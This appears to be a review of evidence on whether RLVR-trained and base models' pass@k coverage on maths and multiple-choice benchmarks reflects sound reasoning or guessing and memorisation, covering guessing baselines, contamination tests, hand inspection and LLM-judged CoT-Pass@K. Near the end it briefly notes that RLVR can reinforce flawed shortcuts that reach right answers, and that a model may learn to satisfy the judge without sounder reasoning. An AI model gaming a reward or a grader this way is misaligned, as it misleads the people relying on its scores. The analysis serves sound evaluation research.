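In *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary*, Yao, Yu and colleagues (2025) reported pass@k up to k = 256 on two multiple-choice benchmarks, ARC-c (school science) and MMLU-Pro (academic subjects). They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on mathematics and tested how this affected other subjects, using 128 random questions from each benchmark. The table compares their MMLU-Pro results with uniform guessing among ten options, the usual number on that benchmark. All figures are percentages.

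| k | Base model | After GRPO | Uniform guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28.1 | 40.1 | 10.0 |
| 8 | 67.6 | 70.8 | 57.0 |
| 16 | 78.1 | 76.9 | 81.5 |
| 64 | 91.6 | 83.7 | 99.9 |
| 256 | 100.0 | 90.6 | 100.0 |

The base model and the uniform guesser both overtake the GRPO version between k = 8 and k = 16. On ARC-c, if each question has four options, the base model falls below uniform guessing by k = 8, scoring 86.5% compared with 90.0% for guessing. Both models score well above the guesser at k = 1, so their answers reflect some knowledge of these subjects. They fall behind at larger k because their samples repeat the same wrong options.

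At k = 256, the GRPO version had never picked the right option on about 12 of the 128 MMLU-Pro questions. This gives some indication of how consistently it chooses wrong answers. But the base model's 100% doesn't show that it could answer every question, because guessing alone also scores 100%.

Yue and colleagues removed multiple-choice questions from the visual reasoning benchmarks they used to measure pass@k. *INFUSER* (2026), which presents a method for training models on their own material, leaves purely multiple-choice tasks out of its pass@k curves because models can guess the answers. On four mathematics benchmarks, its trained version of Qwen3-8B-Base stays above the base model up to k = 128. On BBEH, a general reasoning benchmark with a broader range of answers, the curves cross at k = 4.

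*Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated* (2026) proposes making multiple-choice questions harder to guess by pooling the options of several questions. For example, a model has to match five questions to their answers in one list of 20 options, rather than choose among four options for each question. The chance of guessing all five falls from about 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 1.9 million. With 1,024 attempts, a guesser would have a 63% chance of getting all five right at least once in the original format and a 0.06% chance in the pooled one.

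At large k, pooling helps only if the whole group of questions has to be answered correctly in a single attempt. Otherwise, the chance of guessing the answer to any one question is still 1 in 20, so 100 attempts would almost certainly include a correct guess. Pooling also makes it harder to find an answer by eliminating implausible options, but it doesn't disadvantage a model that recognises the right answer.

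Counting successes also helps separate knowledge from luck. On a question with five options, a random guesser has an 89% chance of being right at least once in ten attempts. According to *Improving Score Reliability of Multiple Choice Benchmarks with Consistency Evaluation* (2025), the chance of being right all ten times is about 1 in 10 million. But ten correct answers only rule out random guessing. A model that always picks the third option would also be right all ten times if that option was correct, unless the order of the options changed between attempts.

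### Guessing the most common answers

Open-ended problems don't come with options, but their answers may still come from a fairly short list. *Keep Guessing?* (Yona, Honovich et al., 2025) tested how many problems such a list would solve, using a baseline called TrainCounts that submits the k most frequent answers in the benchmark's training set for every problem. For MATH, the list begins with 2, 1, 3, 6 and 5, and the first hundred entries include negative numbers, fractions and a few square roots.

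Yona and colleagues compared this baseline, a fixed list of the most common answers, with samples that Brown and colleagues had already collected from Llama 3, Gemma and Pythia models on 128 MATH problems. The 1,000 most common answers covered 73% of the problems. Pythia-160M covered 57% with 10,000 samples, so its coverage need not reflect a large hidden ability. All eight Pythia models fell below the baseline, and most of the correct answers that Yona and colleagues read from the largest one rested on faulty reasoning.

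The result also matters for the pass@k curves on MATH500, which is a subset of the same benchmark. A list of common answers should cover much of MATH500 too, even though some of its answers are roots and fractions that look hard to guess. It should cover less at the k of 128 or 256 that Yue and colleagues used than at 1,000.

To correct for guessing, Yona and colleagues define

normalised coverage = (model's coverage − baseline's coverage) / (1 − baseline's coverage).

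Normalised coverage is 1 if the model solves every problem, 0 if it only matches the baseline, and negative if it does worse. Llama-3-70B-Instruct covers 97% of the problems at k = 1,000, so its normalised coverage is 0.24/0.27, or 0.89.

The formula follows if we assume that a model really solves a share s of the problems and does exactly as well as the baseline on the others. If b is the baseline's coverage, the model's coverage is C = s + (1 − s)b, and solving for s gives (C − b)/(1 − b). This is only an estimate of s, because a model that repeats its wrong answers will do worse than the baseline on the problems it can't solve, and because problems with unusual answers may be harder than average.

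The correction becomes unstable as the guessing baseline approaches 100%, and no correction can recover much information about ability when guessing alone solves nearly every question. In the MMLU-Pro test, the base model scored 85.9% at k = 32 and uniform guessing scores 96.6%, which gives a normalised coverage of about −3.1. Solving one more of the 128 questions would raise that value by about 0.23.

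Yona and colleagues also tested a strategy called Mixture, which takes a few samples from the model and uses the list of common answers for the remaining attempts. The table shows coverage on the MATH problems, in percent.

| Model | k | Model samples only | Ten samples, then common answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 100 | 83 | 83 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 1,000 | 94 | 87 |
| Llama-3-70B-Instruct | 100 | 93 | 90 |
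| Llama-3-70B-Instruct | 1,000 | 97 | 91 |

For the larger model at k = 1,000, replacing 990 of the samples with guesses lowers coverage by only 6 points, or about eight problems. Yona and colleagues take this to suggest that models either know the answer or can't do much better than informed guessing. The comparison shows that most of the later gains in coverage could have come from guessing, so coverage alone is weak evidence that they came from anything else. It doesn't show that the model's later successes were in fact guesses. If the answer to a problem is 12, the list of guesses will contain it whether or not the model would have worked it out properly on its 400th sample.

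A second test used 128 factual questions from EntityQuestions, which models answered without a chain of thought. The baseline guessed the most frequent training answers for each type of question. At large k it outperformed all four models tested, including Gemini-1.5-Pro, and Mixture generally beat both the baseline and the models. The results depended on the type of question. Guessing beat Gemini-Flash on questions about the position an athlete plays, which have only 52 different answers in the training set, but Gemini-Flash did better on questions about the names of people's children, which have 9,608.

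In defence of repeated sampling, strong models beat the baseline on MATH, by a wide margin after normalisation. The baseline also has advantages over blind guessing, since it uses answers from the training set and never repeats one. Yona and colleagues acknowledge that k samples from a model usually contain far fewer than k different answers. A model can therefore score below TrainCounts and still do better than k random draws, with repeats allowed, from the same training set.

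The training answers matter less than one might expect. Yona and colleagues also tried submitting the first k positive integers, which did about as well as TrainCounts up to roughly k = 100, when fractions and negative numbers began to make a difference. Models that have read a great deal of mathematics have probably learned which answers are common, so it seems reasonable to give the guesser that information too. A more serious objection is that TrainCounts never repeats a guess. A baseline that sampled independently from the training answers would be a fairer match for pass@k.

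The method works best for short, structured answers. A list of training answers can understate how easy a question is to guess. Yona and colleagues give the example of asking which land mammal has the longest tail. Few training questions have the answer "giraffe", but someone could reach it by listing every land mammal they know.

### Removing guessable problems

Yue and colleagues tried to remove the guessable problems from AIME 2024. They had the Qwen2.5-7B base model answer each problem repeatedly without chain of thought, and dropped as guessable any problem it got right at least once but less than 5% of the time. They kept problems it got right more often because they thought these were probably easy. On the remaining 18 of the 30 problems, the pass@k curves of the base and RLVR models showed much the same pattern as before.

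This is some evidence that bare guessing didn't create the crossover, but the filter misses many problems that can be solved by guessing. How many it misses depends on the number of direct answers sampled, which Yue and colleagues don't report. If a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of guessing an answer, 100 direct attempts will miss it 90% of the time. The problem then stays in the benchmark, even though 1,024 guesses would have a 64% chance of solving it. Catching 95% of such problems would take about 3,000 direct attempts per problem.

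The filter also tests only for lucky direct guesses. Faulty reasoning can lead a model to numbers it would rarely guess directly, so a problem can pass the filter and the model can still get it right by luck when it writes out its working.

The rule for keeping problems also does nothing to exclude recall. AIME problems usually take several steps to solve, so a model that often gives the right answer immediately may be remembering it. The rule counts these problems as easy and keeps them.

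### Recall of benchmark problems

Wu and colleagues tested for recall by giving a model only the first part of a benchmark problem and checking whether it completed the wording exactly and whether its continuation contained the right answer. A model that can do this reliably has very probably seen the problem before. The table shows the percentage of exact completions, then of correct answers, when models saw the first 60% of each problem.

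| Benchmark | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6 / 53.6 | 21.2 / 30.8 | 3.8 / 2.4 |
| AMC | 42.2 / 43.4 | 33.7 / 24.1 | 0.0 / 1.2 |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0 / 13.3 | 13.3 / 6.7 | 0.0 / 0.0 |
| AIME 2025 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 0.0 / 0.0 |
| Minerva | 0.4 / 2.9 | 0.4 / 2.6 | 0.0 / 1.1 |
| LiveMathBench (May 2025) | 0.0 / 2.0 | 0.0 / 3.0 | 0.0 / 1.0 |

The Qwen2.5 models can reproduce the wording of many problems in the older competition benchmarks but almost none in the newer ones. On AIME 2024, Qwen2.5-Math-7B got four of the 30 answers right whether it was given the whole problem or only the first 40%. On AIME 2025, it got five right with the whole problem and none with the first 40%.

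The Qwen3 base models show the same pattern. Given the first 60% of a problem's text, Qwen3-8B-Base, the starting model for the *INFUSER* curves, reproduced the rest exactly for 32% of MATH-500 problems and 23% of AIME 2024 problems. The post-trained Qwen3-8B did so for only 6% and 0%. Post-training may have erased the memorized text, or only made the model less likely to continue an unfinished question, so a low completion rate doesn't prove that a benchmark was absent from a model's training data.

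The completion test may also understate how much recall adds at large k. These results come from greedy decoding (temperature zero), which gives one output per problem. Memorized text that appears once in 500 samples would almost certainly not show up in the test, but the problem would count as solved in pass@1024.

The effect of recall on the crossover depends on how strongly the answer is memorized. If both the base model and its RLVR version reproduce an answer in most samples, the problem counts as solved for both at any k and doesn't affect which one is ahead. A weakly memorized answer raises the base model's coverage at large k, just as a rarely used skill would, and coverage falls if RLVR erases the memory.

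The Minerva results support the crossover, because the 32-billion-parameter base model's 9-point lead was on this benchmark and there is little sign that the smaller Qwen2.5 models have memorised it. Wu and colleagues didn't test the larger model, which might have memorised more of it.

Truncated problems can also show how a model guesses. With 60% of each AIME 2025 problem visible and 16 samples per problem, Qwen2.5-7B produced the right answer twice in 480 attempts. A uniform guesser would average about 0.5 correct answers in the same number of attempts. Two correct answers are too few to estimate a rate, but a larger run would provide a baseline that reflects the model's own guessing habits.

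Wu and colleagues also trained models with random rewards, which give no information about which answers are right. This raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on MATH-500 but gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct little or no benefit. They conclude that the training helped Qwen retrieve memorised answers. They also point out a simpler explanation for part of the gain. Before any training, Qwen scored 72.2% with plain prompts but only 50.6% with its official chat format, so much of the apparent improvement came from adapting to that format.

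To test this on problems that no model could have seen, they generated RandomCalculation, a set of arithmetic expressions with up to 20 steps. The answers are often long decimals such as 6490.42220471333, which a model is also very unlikely to guess. Training with random rewards produced no reliable improvement on these problems, but training with correct rewards did. With correct rewards, Qwen2.5-Math-7B ended up above the best of 16 samples from its untrained version, while Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct did not.

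Wu and colleagues' result shows that RLVR can improve performance without any help from recall. They also say that the trained Qwen model surpassed its base model's performance boundary, but the reward gave partial credit for answers close to the right one, and 16 samples are far too few to establish such a boundary. The base model might have caught up with more samples.

### Problems newer than the model

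The most direct way to exclude recall is to use problems published after the model's training data was collected. The Qwen2.5 models came out in September 2024, and AIME 2025 took place in February 2025. In experiments by Yao and colleagues, Qwen2.5-Math-7B solved 14 of the 30 AIME 2025 problems (46.7%) with 256 samples per problem. A uniform guesser with as many samples would solve about seven on average, and 14 or more only about once in 300 tries. The model therefore probably worked out some of these problems, though a model that favoured common AIME answers would guess somewhat better than a uniform guesser.

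Yue and colleagues also found that the starting model overtook its RLVR version at large k on 279 coding problems from LiveCodeBench, published between August 2024 and January 2025. Neither guessing nor recall of the exact problems explains this result well, because guesses rarely pass a full set of tests and many of the problems were published after Qwen2.5 was released. However, a new problem can resemble an old one, so a model may still succeed by adapting a solution it remembers.

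Even on new problems, a weak model can reach correct answers by guessing. Yao and colleagues also tested Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, an instruction-tuned model, on AIME 2025. With 256 samples per problem, it found the correct answer to 11 of the 30 problems, and its GRPO-trained version found five. The difference may not reflect a real loss of coverage, because uniform guessing would get 11 or more about 6% of the time and five or fewer about 30% of the time. The starting model was right in only 0.4% of single attempts, so without reading its solutions it is hard to tell how many of the 11 problems it really solved.

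## Reading the reasoning behind rare correct answers

The most direct way to check whether a correct answer came from sound reasoning is to read the solution. Several groups have read solutions with correct answers by hand, and their results differ widely. In one inspection more than 90% of the solutions were valid, and in another only one in ten was. Most of the difference comes from how hard the problems were for the model. In addition, some groups counted valid solutions, while others counted problems with at least one valid solution.

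### Counting valid solutions

Brown and colleagues read 105 correct solutions by Llama-3-8B-Instruct to GSM8K problems to see whether correct answers came with reasoning that a checking program could recognise. They grouped 128 problems by the model's success rate, picked some of them, and read three correct solutions to each.

| Success rate | Problems in group | Solutions read | Valid | Invalid | Wrong answer key |
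|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–10% | 5 | 15 | 11 | 1 | 3 |
| 10–25% | 10 | 30 | 27 | 3 | 0 |
| 25–75% | 29 | 30 | 28 | 2 | 0 |
| 75–100% | 84 | 30 | 30 | 0 | 0 |

In total, 96 of the 105 solutions (91%) were valid. The first row matters most for coverage because it contains the rare successes. Excluding the problem with the wrong answer key, 11 of the 12 solutions in that row were valid, so each of the other four problems had at least two valid solutions. This is encouraging, but four grade-school problems are limited evidence for a general claim.

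The fifth problem is the one that Llama-3-70B-Instruct was never marked as solving because the answer key was wrong. Some answers from the weaker Llama-3-8B-Instruct matched that key, so the problem counted toward its coverage even though those answers were incorrect.

Yona and colleagues got nearly the opposite result with Pythia-12B, the best of the models that scored lower than guessing from their list of common answers. They sampled ten of its correct answers to MATH problems and found invalid reasoning in nine.

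One of these problems is about two cyclists, Josh and Mike, who live 13 miles apart and ride towards each other. When they meet, Josh has been riding for twice as long as Mike, at four-fifths of Mike's speed. The question is how far Mike has ridden. Josh has covered 2 × 4/5 = 1.6 times Mike's distance, so 13 miles is 2.6 times Mike's distance, and Mike has ridden 5 miles. Pythia-12B's solution starts with Josh riding 2 × 5 = 10 miles, without explaining where the 5 comes from. It then gives Mike's distance as both x and 4x, sets 10 = 4x, and concludes that x = 5, although 10/4 is 2.5. It never uses the 13 miles. The final answer is still correct, and 5 is the fifth most common answer in the MATH training set.

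Ten solutions are enough to show that valid reasoning was not the norm for this model, but too few to measure how common it was. The exact binomial 95% interval for the share of valid solutions is 0.3% to 45%.

Deng, Chen and colleagues (2025) report a more favourable result in *From Trial-and-Error to Improvement*, a study of how models explore during RLVR. They inspected a random sample of outputs and found that valid reasoning supported most correct answers, especially at larger k. They give no counts or criterion for this finding, so it is weak evidence. The remark about larger k is also hard to interpret, because an individual solution doesn't belong to any particular k.

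### Counting problems with a valid solution

Yue and colleagues focused on problems that a model solved in more than 0% but less than 5% of its samples, where luck is most likely to matter. On GSM8K and AIME 2024, they read every chain of thought that reached a correct answer to these problems and counted the problems with at least one chain whose reasoning was correct. For AIME 2024, they first removed problems that the base model could sometimes guess without reasoning. The table shows exact 95% intervals.

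| Problems | Model | With a correct chain | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Base | 24 of 25 | 80% to 99.9% |
| GSM8K | RLVR | 23 of 25 | 74% to 99% |
| AIME 2024, filtered | Base | 5 of 6 | 36% to 99.6% |
| AIME 2024, filtered | RLVR | 4 of 6 | 22% to 96% |
| Visual mathematics | Starting model | 7 of 8 | 47% to 99.7% |
| Visual mathematics | RLVR | 7 of 8 | 47% to 99.7% |

The GSM8K result is strong evidence about hard grade-school problems. The AIME result is much weaker evidence about competition problems, because 5 of 6 is compatible with a true share of only about a third among similar problems. The table also can't show whether the base model or the RLVR model reasons better on hard problems, since each model's list contains the problems that were hard for that model, and the two lists may differ.

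These counts can be used to check the crossover. On AIME 2024, the base model solved 23 problems and the RLVR model solved 19. If both sets of counts come from the same samples, removing the problems without a clearly correct chain still leaves the base model ahead, with 21 or 22 problems to the RLVR model's 17. But this check covers only the 18 problems that passed the filter, and lucky answers are more likely on the 12 that didn't.

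A high count of problems with a sound success says little about the share of successes that are sound. If a problem has m correct samples and a share q of the model's successes on it are sound, the chance that at least one of the m is sound is

1 − (1 − q)^m.

A success rate just below 5% in 1,024 samples means about 50 correct answers. Even if only one in 20 of those came from sound reasoning, there would be a 92% chance that at least one did. A model could therefore pass this test on nearly every such problem while most of its correct answers came from unsound reasoning. Yue and colleagues read all the correct chains for GSM8K and AIME, so they could have counted how many were sound, but they report only the number of problems with at least one sound chain.

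The test is much harder to pass when a problem has only one or two correct samples, and those problems determine pass@k at large k. It would help to know how many correct samples each of the six AIME problems had.

In *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025) collected 32 problems that an RLVR-trained version of Qwen3-4B-Base answered correctly at least once in 32 attempts, but for which every correct answer rested on flawed reasoning. Pass@32 would count all 32 problems as solved. The researchers selected the problems for this property, so the sample shows that such cases occur but not how often.

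### Readers and their standards

How many correct solutions count as sound depends on what the reader will accept. Four annotators working with Mang and colleagues sorted the flaws in the same model's correct solutions into six kinds. The problems came from AIME 2024, AMC 2023, MATH500 and the olympiad-level set OlympiadBench.

| Flaw | Example | Count |
|---|---|---|
| Unchecked condition | Dividing by x without checking that x is not zero | 34 |
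| Numerical coincidence | Cancelling the sixes in 16/64 to get 1/4 | 22 |
| Miracle step | The correct result appears with no derivation | 21 |
| Generalising from cases | Testing n = 1, 2 and 3 and asserting the rule for all n | 21 |
| Unverified assumption | Assuming without proof that a triangle is equilateral | 18 |
| Harmless error | Finding x = −5 instead of 5 when the question asks for the absolute value of x | 15 |

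A written proof would lose marks for any of these flaws, but some are stronger evidence of luck than others. A student who spots a pattern in three cases and assumes it holds has done some of the mathematics, and this is often sensible in a competition that asks only for a number. Miracle steps and numerical coincidences fit the guessing objection better, and they make up about a third of the 131 flaws.

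Mang and colleagues also looked for the source of the miracle steps. They made the model answer without reasoning and used a search procedure to find its 64 most probable answers. These included the correct answer for 83% of the problems with miracle steps, compared with 63% of the problems with other flaws. They suggest that the model had memorised some of these answers and jumped to them when its derivation failed, but they acknowledge that the evidence is only correlational.

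Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) used a different standard in *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning*. Their annotators rejected a correct answer if the solution skipped an essential step or contained a logical, conceptual or calculation error, including calculation errors that might cancel out. They were allowed to ignore minor errors that didn't affect the answer.

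The two AIME solutions that Yue and colleagues print as correct show how much is left to the annotator's judgment. In the first, two errors of 100 cancel, and an annotator following Wang and Yang's rules would probably reject it. The second counts the ways to fill a grid of two rows and three columns with digits so that the two row numbers add up to 999 and the three column numbers add up to 99. It concludes from the first condition that the two digits in each column add up to 9. This is true, because two digits can't add up to 19 and so nothing carries over, but the solution doesn't include that explanation. Readers might disagree about whether the omission is a gap or just skips a routine step.

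Yue and colleagues left out a seventh hard AIME problem that the base model had solved, because skipped steps made the reasoning ambiguous. Including it would change the result from 5 of 6 (83%) to either 5 of 7 (71%) or 6 of 7 (86%).

Yue and colleagues read the solutions themselves, and they mention no second reader or attempt to hide which model had written each one. Their hypothesis about the base model could have influenced their reading, because their criterion left room for judgement. Knowing that an answer is correct can also make a reader more lenient. A better design would use at least two readers who don't know the source of each solution, mix in solutions with wrong answers, and report how often the readers agreed. Competition problems can still be too hard for the readers, and Mang and colleagues dropped four that were beyond their annotators or that they weren't sure they understood.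 Reading is also slow, so later studies have used language models instead, although *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT? (2026)* questions how well they judge the reasoning.

Reading a solution tests only the written text, which may not reflect how the model reached its answer. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces (2026)* points out that a chain of thought can help a model reach the right answer without being a valid derivation of it, so an invalid chain doesn't prove that the model guessed. A model can also produce a valid chain by reproducing a memorised solution step by step. This is a real possibility on AIME 2024, since Qwen2.5-7B can complete the wording of some of the problems from memory.

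### Model strength and problem difficulty

The results of Brown and colleagues and of Yona and colleagues are compatible. On any problem, the share of successes that are sound is s/(s + g), where s and g are the probabilities of a sound and an unsound success. Suppose a model has a 0.5% chance of reaching the correct answer by luck. If it also works the problem out half the time, 99% of its successes are sound. If it works the problem out only once in 2,000 samples, 9% are. Llama-3-8B-Instruct on grade-school problems resembles the first case, and Pythia-12B on MATH resembles the second.

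A correct answer can be rare and still come from sound reasoning. Llama's rare correct answers on GSM8K mostly came from valid reasoning, probably because it could approach the problems correctly but usually made a mistake along the way. A rare correct answer becomes doubtful when the model is as likely to reach it by luck as by sound reasoning.

Other inspections support this account. Annotators for *ProcessBench (2024)*, a test of whether models can find errors in reasoning, found wrong steps in 3.5% of solutions with correct final answers on GSM8K, 18.8% on MATH, 32.2% on OlympiadBench and 51.8% on Omni-MATH. The last figure is a problem for the pass@k argument because the longest training run by Yue and colleagues lost coverage most clearly on Omni-MATH, and they didn't inspect solutions from that benchmark. But the annotators weren't looking specifically at rare correct answers, so the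 share with sound reasoning could be higher or lower on the problems lost after RLVR.

Wang, Yang and colleagues also found that the share of correct answers with unsound reasoning rose with difficulty when they tested Qwen2.5-Math-72B-Instruct on three benchmarks. On AIME problems, they compared its pass@N with best-of-N, in which a second model scores N solutions and picks one. Pass@N was far higher when scored by the grader, but the gap was smaller after humans checked the reasoning. So the extra successes that only pass@N counts were disproportionately unsound. This is some of the best evidence that coverage overstates ability on hard problems, although it comes from an instruction-tuned model rather than a base model.

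Stronger models give fewer correct answers with unsound reasoning, even on problems chosen to expose it. On the 32 problems collected by Mang and colleagues, the reasoning was unsound in 12 of o4-mini's 25 correct answers, compared with 4 of GPT-5's 29. Size alone doesn't explain such differences. Wang, Yang and colleagues found that unsound reasoning made up a smaller share of correct AIME answers for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct than for the general-purpose Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, which skipped more steps and made more logical errors.

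### Scope and the height of the curve

"At least one" is the right criterion for claiming that a problem is within a model's scope, because one sound solution that the model didn't memorise is enough, however many other answers were right by luck. The inspections by Yue and colleagues make that claim plausible for most of the hard problems they checked.

The height of a pass@k curve depends on how often successes occur. Suppose a model answers a problem correctly in 10 of 1,024 samples, and the reasoning is sound in one of those ten. The problem passes the "at least one" test. If these frequencies are the true rates, pass@128 is 72%, but the chance of getting at least one correct answer with sound reasoning in 128 samples is only 12%. At k = 1,024, the figures are nearly 100% and 63%.

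The same correction could move the crossover in either direction, depending on how the share of correct answers reached by sound reasoning differs between the base model and its RLVR version. RLVR rewards lucky answers as much as sound ones, so the trained model's share could be lower or higher. To find out, researchers would need to count each model's sound and unsound successes on each problem, starting with the problems that only the base model solved.

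## Checking the reasoning by machine: CoT-Pass@K

Counting sound and unsound successes on every problem would mean reading thousands of solutions, too many for people to check by hand. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026) used a language model as the judge instead. Under their measure, CoT-Pass@K, a correct final answer counts only if the judge also accepts the reasoning. On two years of AIME problems, an RLVR-trained model beat its base model on this measure at every K up to 1,024. If the judge's verdicts are accurate, much of the base model's coverage on those problems came from unsound successes.

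### How the measure works

For each problem, Wen and colleagues draw n samples and make two counts. C is the number of samples with a correct final answer (c in the pass@k estimator). D is the number with both a correct answer and a chain of thought that the judge approves. CoT-Pass@K is the usual subset estimator with D in place of C:

estimate of CoT-Pass@K = 1 − (n − D choose K) / (n choose K),

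where "n choose K" is the binomial coefficient written as C(n, k) in the pass@k estimator, since C is now a count. They also calculate D/C, the share of correct answers that come with correct reasoning, and call it P(CC|CA). With a perfect judge, D/n would estimate the rate of sound successes, s, and (C − D)/n the rate of unsound ones, g.

On Problem 3 of the 2024 AIME I, the base model Qwen2.5-32B gave the right answer in 43 of 1,024 samples, and a judge approved the reasoning in four of them. P(CC|CA) for this problem is therefore 9%. Pass@128 is 99.7%, but CoT-Pass@128 is 41%.

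The judge in the main experiments is DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, a reasoning model with 8 billion parameters. It receives the problem and the solution, but no reference solution. Its instructions are to check each step, list any omissions and any errors in calculation, logic or concepts, and finish with a yes or a no.

The judge sometimes gives different verdicts on the same chain, so Wen and colleagues run it three times on every chain and combine the verdicts in three ways. A chain needs at least one approval under the any-correct rule, two under the majority rule, and three under the all-correct rule. They plot the results for all three rules to show how much the choice matters.

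### Results on AIME and other benchmarks

The main comparison is between Qwen2.5-32B and DAPO-Qwen-32B. Another group trained the second model from the first on 17,000 mathematics problems with integer answers, using DAPO, an openly published training recipe based on GRPO. DAPO-Qwen-32B leads on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 at every K. The two models differ little on MATH-500 and AMC23 at large K, and RLVR brings no improvement on Minerva.

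Wen and colleagues suggest that the base model either solves MATH-500 and AMC23 problems easily or has memorized the solutions. Memorization is plausible, since smaller Qwen2.5 models can complete many of those problems from memory. For Minerva, they point to a mismatch with the training data, because the benchmark contains many physics problems and non-integer answers. Both explanations are reasonable, but they mean that the evidence for a wider reasoning boundary in mathematics comes from 60 AIME problems.

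They repeated the AIME check with two larger judges, gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, and found the same trends. For gpt-oss-120b, they also published the per-problem counts under the majority rule. The table shows how many of the 30 problems in each year had at least one success in 1,024 samples.

| Success criterion | Base model | RLVR model |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, correct answer | 26 | 27 |
| AIME 2024, correct answer and approved reasoning | 15 | 23 |
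| AIME 2025, correct answer | 23 | 26 |
| AIME 2025, correct answer and approved reasoning | 9 | 23 |

In the published AIME counts, the trained model is ahead of the base model on plain pass@K at every K, although Wen and colleagues write that the base model catches up with it and even surpasses it on that measure. Checking the reasoning widens the trained model's lead from one problem to eight on AIME 2024, and from three to 14 on AIME 2025.

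Many of the base model's successes look like luck. On six of the 23 AIME 2025 problems it solved, only one of 1,024 samples had the correct answer, which is about what uniform guessing would produce, and the judge approved none of those six samples. On one of these problems, Problem 2 of the AIME I, the trained model answered correctly in 1,016 samples, and the judge approved 978.

The paper's claims became more modest between versions. An earlier version with the same title (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) called pass@K a flawed measure of reasoning. The 2026 version calls it unreliable for base models on hard mathematics problems with simple answers and accepts it for code. It also says that an extended boundary shows up only with a suitable training recipe and hard, uncontaminated benchmarks.

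### A rhombus mistaken for a square

One rejected solution shows what the judge can catch. Problem 9 of the 2024 AIME I concerns a rhombus ABCD whose corners lie on the hyperbola x²/20 − y²/24 = 1 and whose diagonals cross at the origin. The task is to find the greatest number that is less than BD² for every such rhombus. The answer is 480, because BD² falls towards 480 but never reaches it as the other diagonal tilts towards an asymptote of the hyperbola.

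The base model's solution starts with the incorrect inference that the rhombus must be a square because its diagonals are perpendicular and bisect each other, which is true of every rhombus. It then uses a for the length of the diagonal, places the point where the diagonals cross at (a/2, a/2) instead of the origin, and assumes that this point lies on the hyperbola. Substituting the point into the equation gives a²/20 = 24, so a² = 480.

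The solution reaches the right answer because two mistakes cancel. First, it considers only a square, so it could not have found a bound that holds for every rhombus. A square on this hyperbola has BD² = 960. Second, it places the square's corner at (a/2, a/2), which is a/√2 from the origin, when the corner is actually a/2 away along the line y = x. This halves BD² to 480, the correct answer.

The 8-billion-parameter judge identified both the false claim about the square and the misplaced point. The base model answered this problem correctly in 18 of 1,024 samples, and gpt-oss-120b approved none of them. The trained model answered it correctly in 515 samples, and gpt-oss-120b approved 289 of them.

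### Why rewarding answers can favour sound reasoning

RLVR rewards only the final answer, so it is not obvious why it should improve the reasoning. Wen and colleagues prove a theorem about this for GRPO. Let q be the probability that the model writes a correct chain of thought. Let α be the chance that a correct chain leads to a correct answer, and β the chance that an incorrect chain does. The average reward is then

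μ = qα + (1 − q)β.

GRPO scores each sample by its advantage, which is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the standard deviation σ of the group's rewards. In a large group, the expected advantages are

correct chain: (1 − q)(α − β)/σ,

incorrect chain: −q(α − β)/σ.

If α is greater than β, correct chains have a positive advantage on average and incorrect ones a negative advantage. Training therefore makes correct chains more likely, even though the reward does not directly depend on whether the chain is correct.

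Suppose that 10% of chains are correct, that correct chains give the right answer 90% of the time, and that incorrect chains do so 5% of the time. The expected advantage is about 2.2 for a correct chain and −0.25 for an incorrect one. But the −0.25 is an average over all incorrect chains. An incorrect chain that reaches the right answer has an advantage of 2.5, the same as a correct chain that reaches it.

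This allows a failure that Wen and colleagues concede. A base model may have picked up a bias or false belief in pretraining that regularly leads to the right answer on some kind of problem, and RLVR will then reinforce it. In the example, a flawed shortcut that worked 95% of the time would have an expected advantage of 2.4, higher than that of correct reasoning. Wen and colleagues suspect that such effects explain the poor readability and mixed languages in the output of DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which DeepSeek trained by applying reinforcement learning directly to a base model.

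On Problem 7 of the 2024 AIME I, the trained model answered correctly in 1,023 of 1,024 samples, but gpt-oss-120b approved the reasoning in only 127. On Problem 15, the model answered correctly in 1,010 samples, and gpt-oss-120b approved 48. The model may have learned to reach these answers through unsound reasoning, or gpt-oss-120b may be rejecting acceptable reasoning.

Measured soundness also depends on how one averages. Across all correct answers on AIME 2024, gpt-oss-120b approved the reasoning in 64% of the base model's and 58% of the trained model's. When P(CC|CA) is instead averaged over the problems that each model answered correctly at least once, the base model scores 30% and the trained model 47%. The order reverses because the base model gets most of its correct answers on a few easy problems, where its reasoning is usually sound.

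The theorem does not settle whether RLVR teaches a model anything new. Training can reinforce a correct chain only if the model has already sampled it, so the theorem explains how sound reasoning that was rare becomes common, which is what Yue and colleagues say happens. The theorem also applies only to the training problems, and Wen and colleagues acknowledge that it guarantees nothing about new ones.

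### Soundness during training

Wen and colleagues also reran the DAPO recipe to see when the reasoning improved. Their run took more than two weeks on 32 GPUs and reached about 44% accuracy, below the 50% the recipe's developers had reported. P(CC|CA) rose from the first steps on both easy and hard training problems. A problem counted as easy if the base model had solved it at least once in 64 samples. CoT-Pass@K on AIME 2024 improved noticeably within 20 steps, each consisting of 16 updates to the model's weights.

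Answer accuracy improved much faster than the soundness of the reasoning. After 400 steps, the model answered most of the fully learned training problems correctly almost every time, but the median P(CC|CA) on them was only about 0.7. When every answer in a group is correct, GRPO gives all the samples the same reward, so none has an advantage over the others and flawed solutions remain as common as before.

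All these measurements come from the 8-billion-parameter judge. Wen and colleagues note that the model may simply have learned to write chains in which this judge finds no errors. Training never used the judge's verdicts, so it did not directly reward the model for getting the judge's approval, but the judge could still approve longer and more orderly solutions more often even if they were no sounder.

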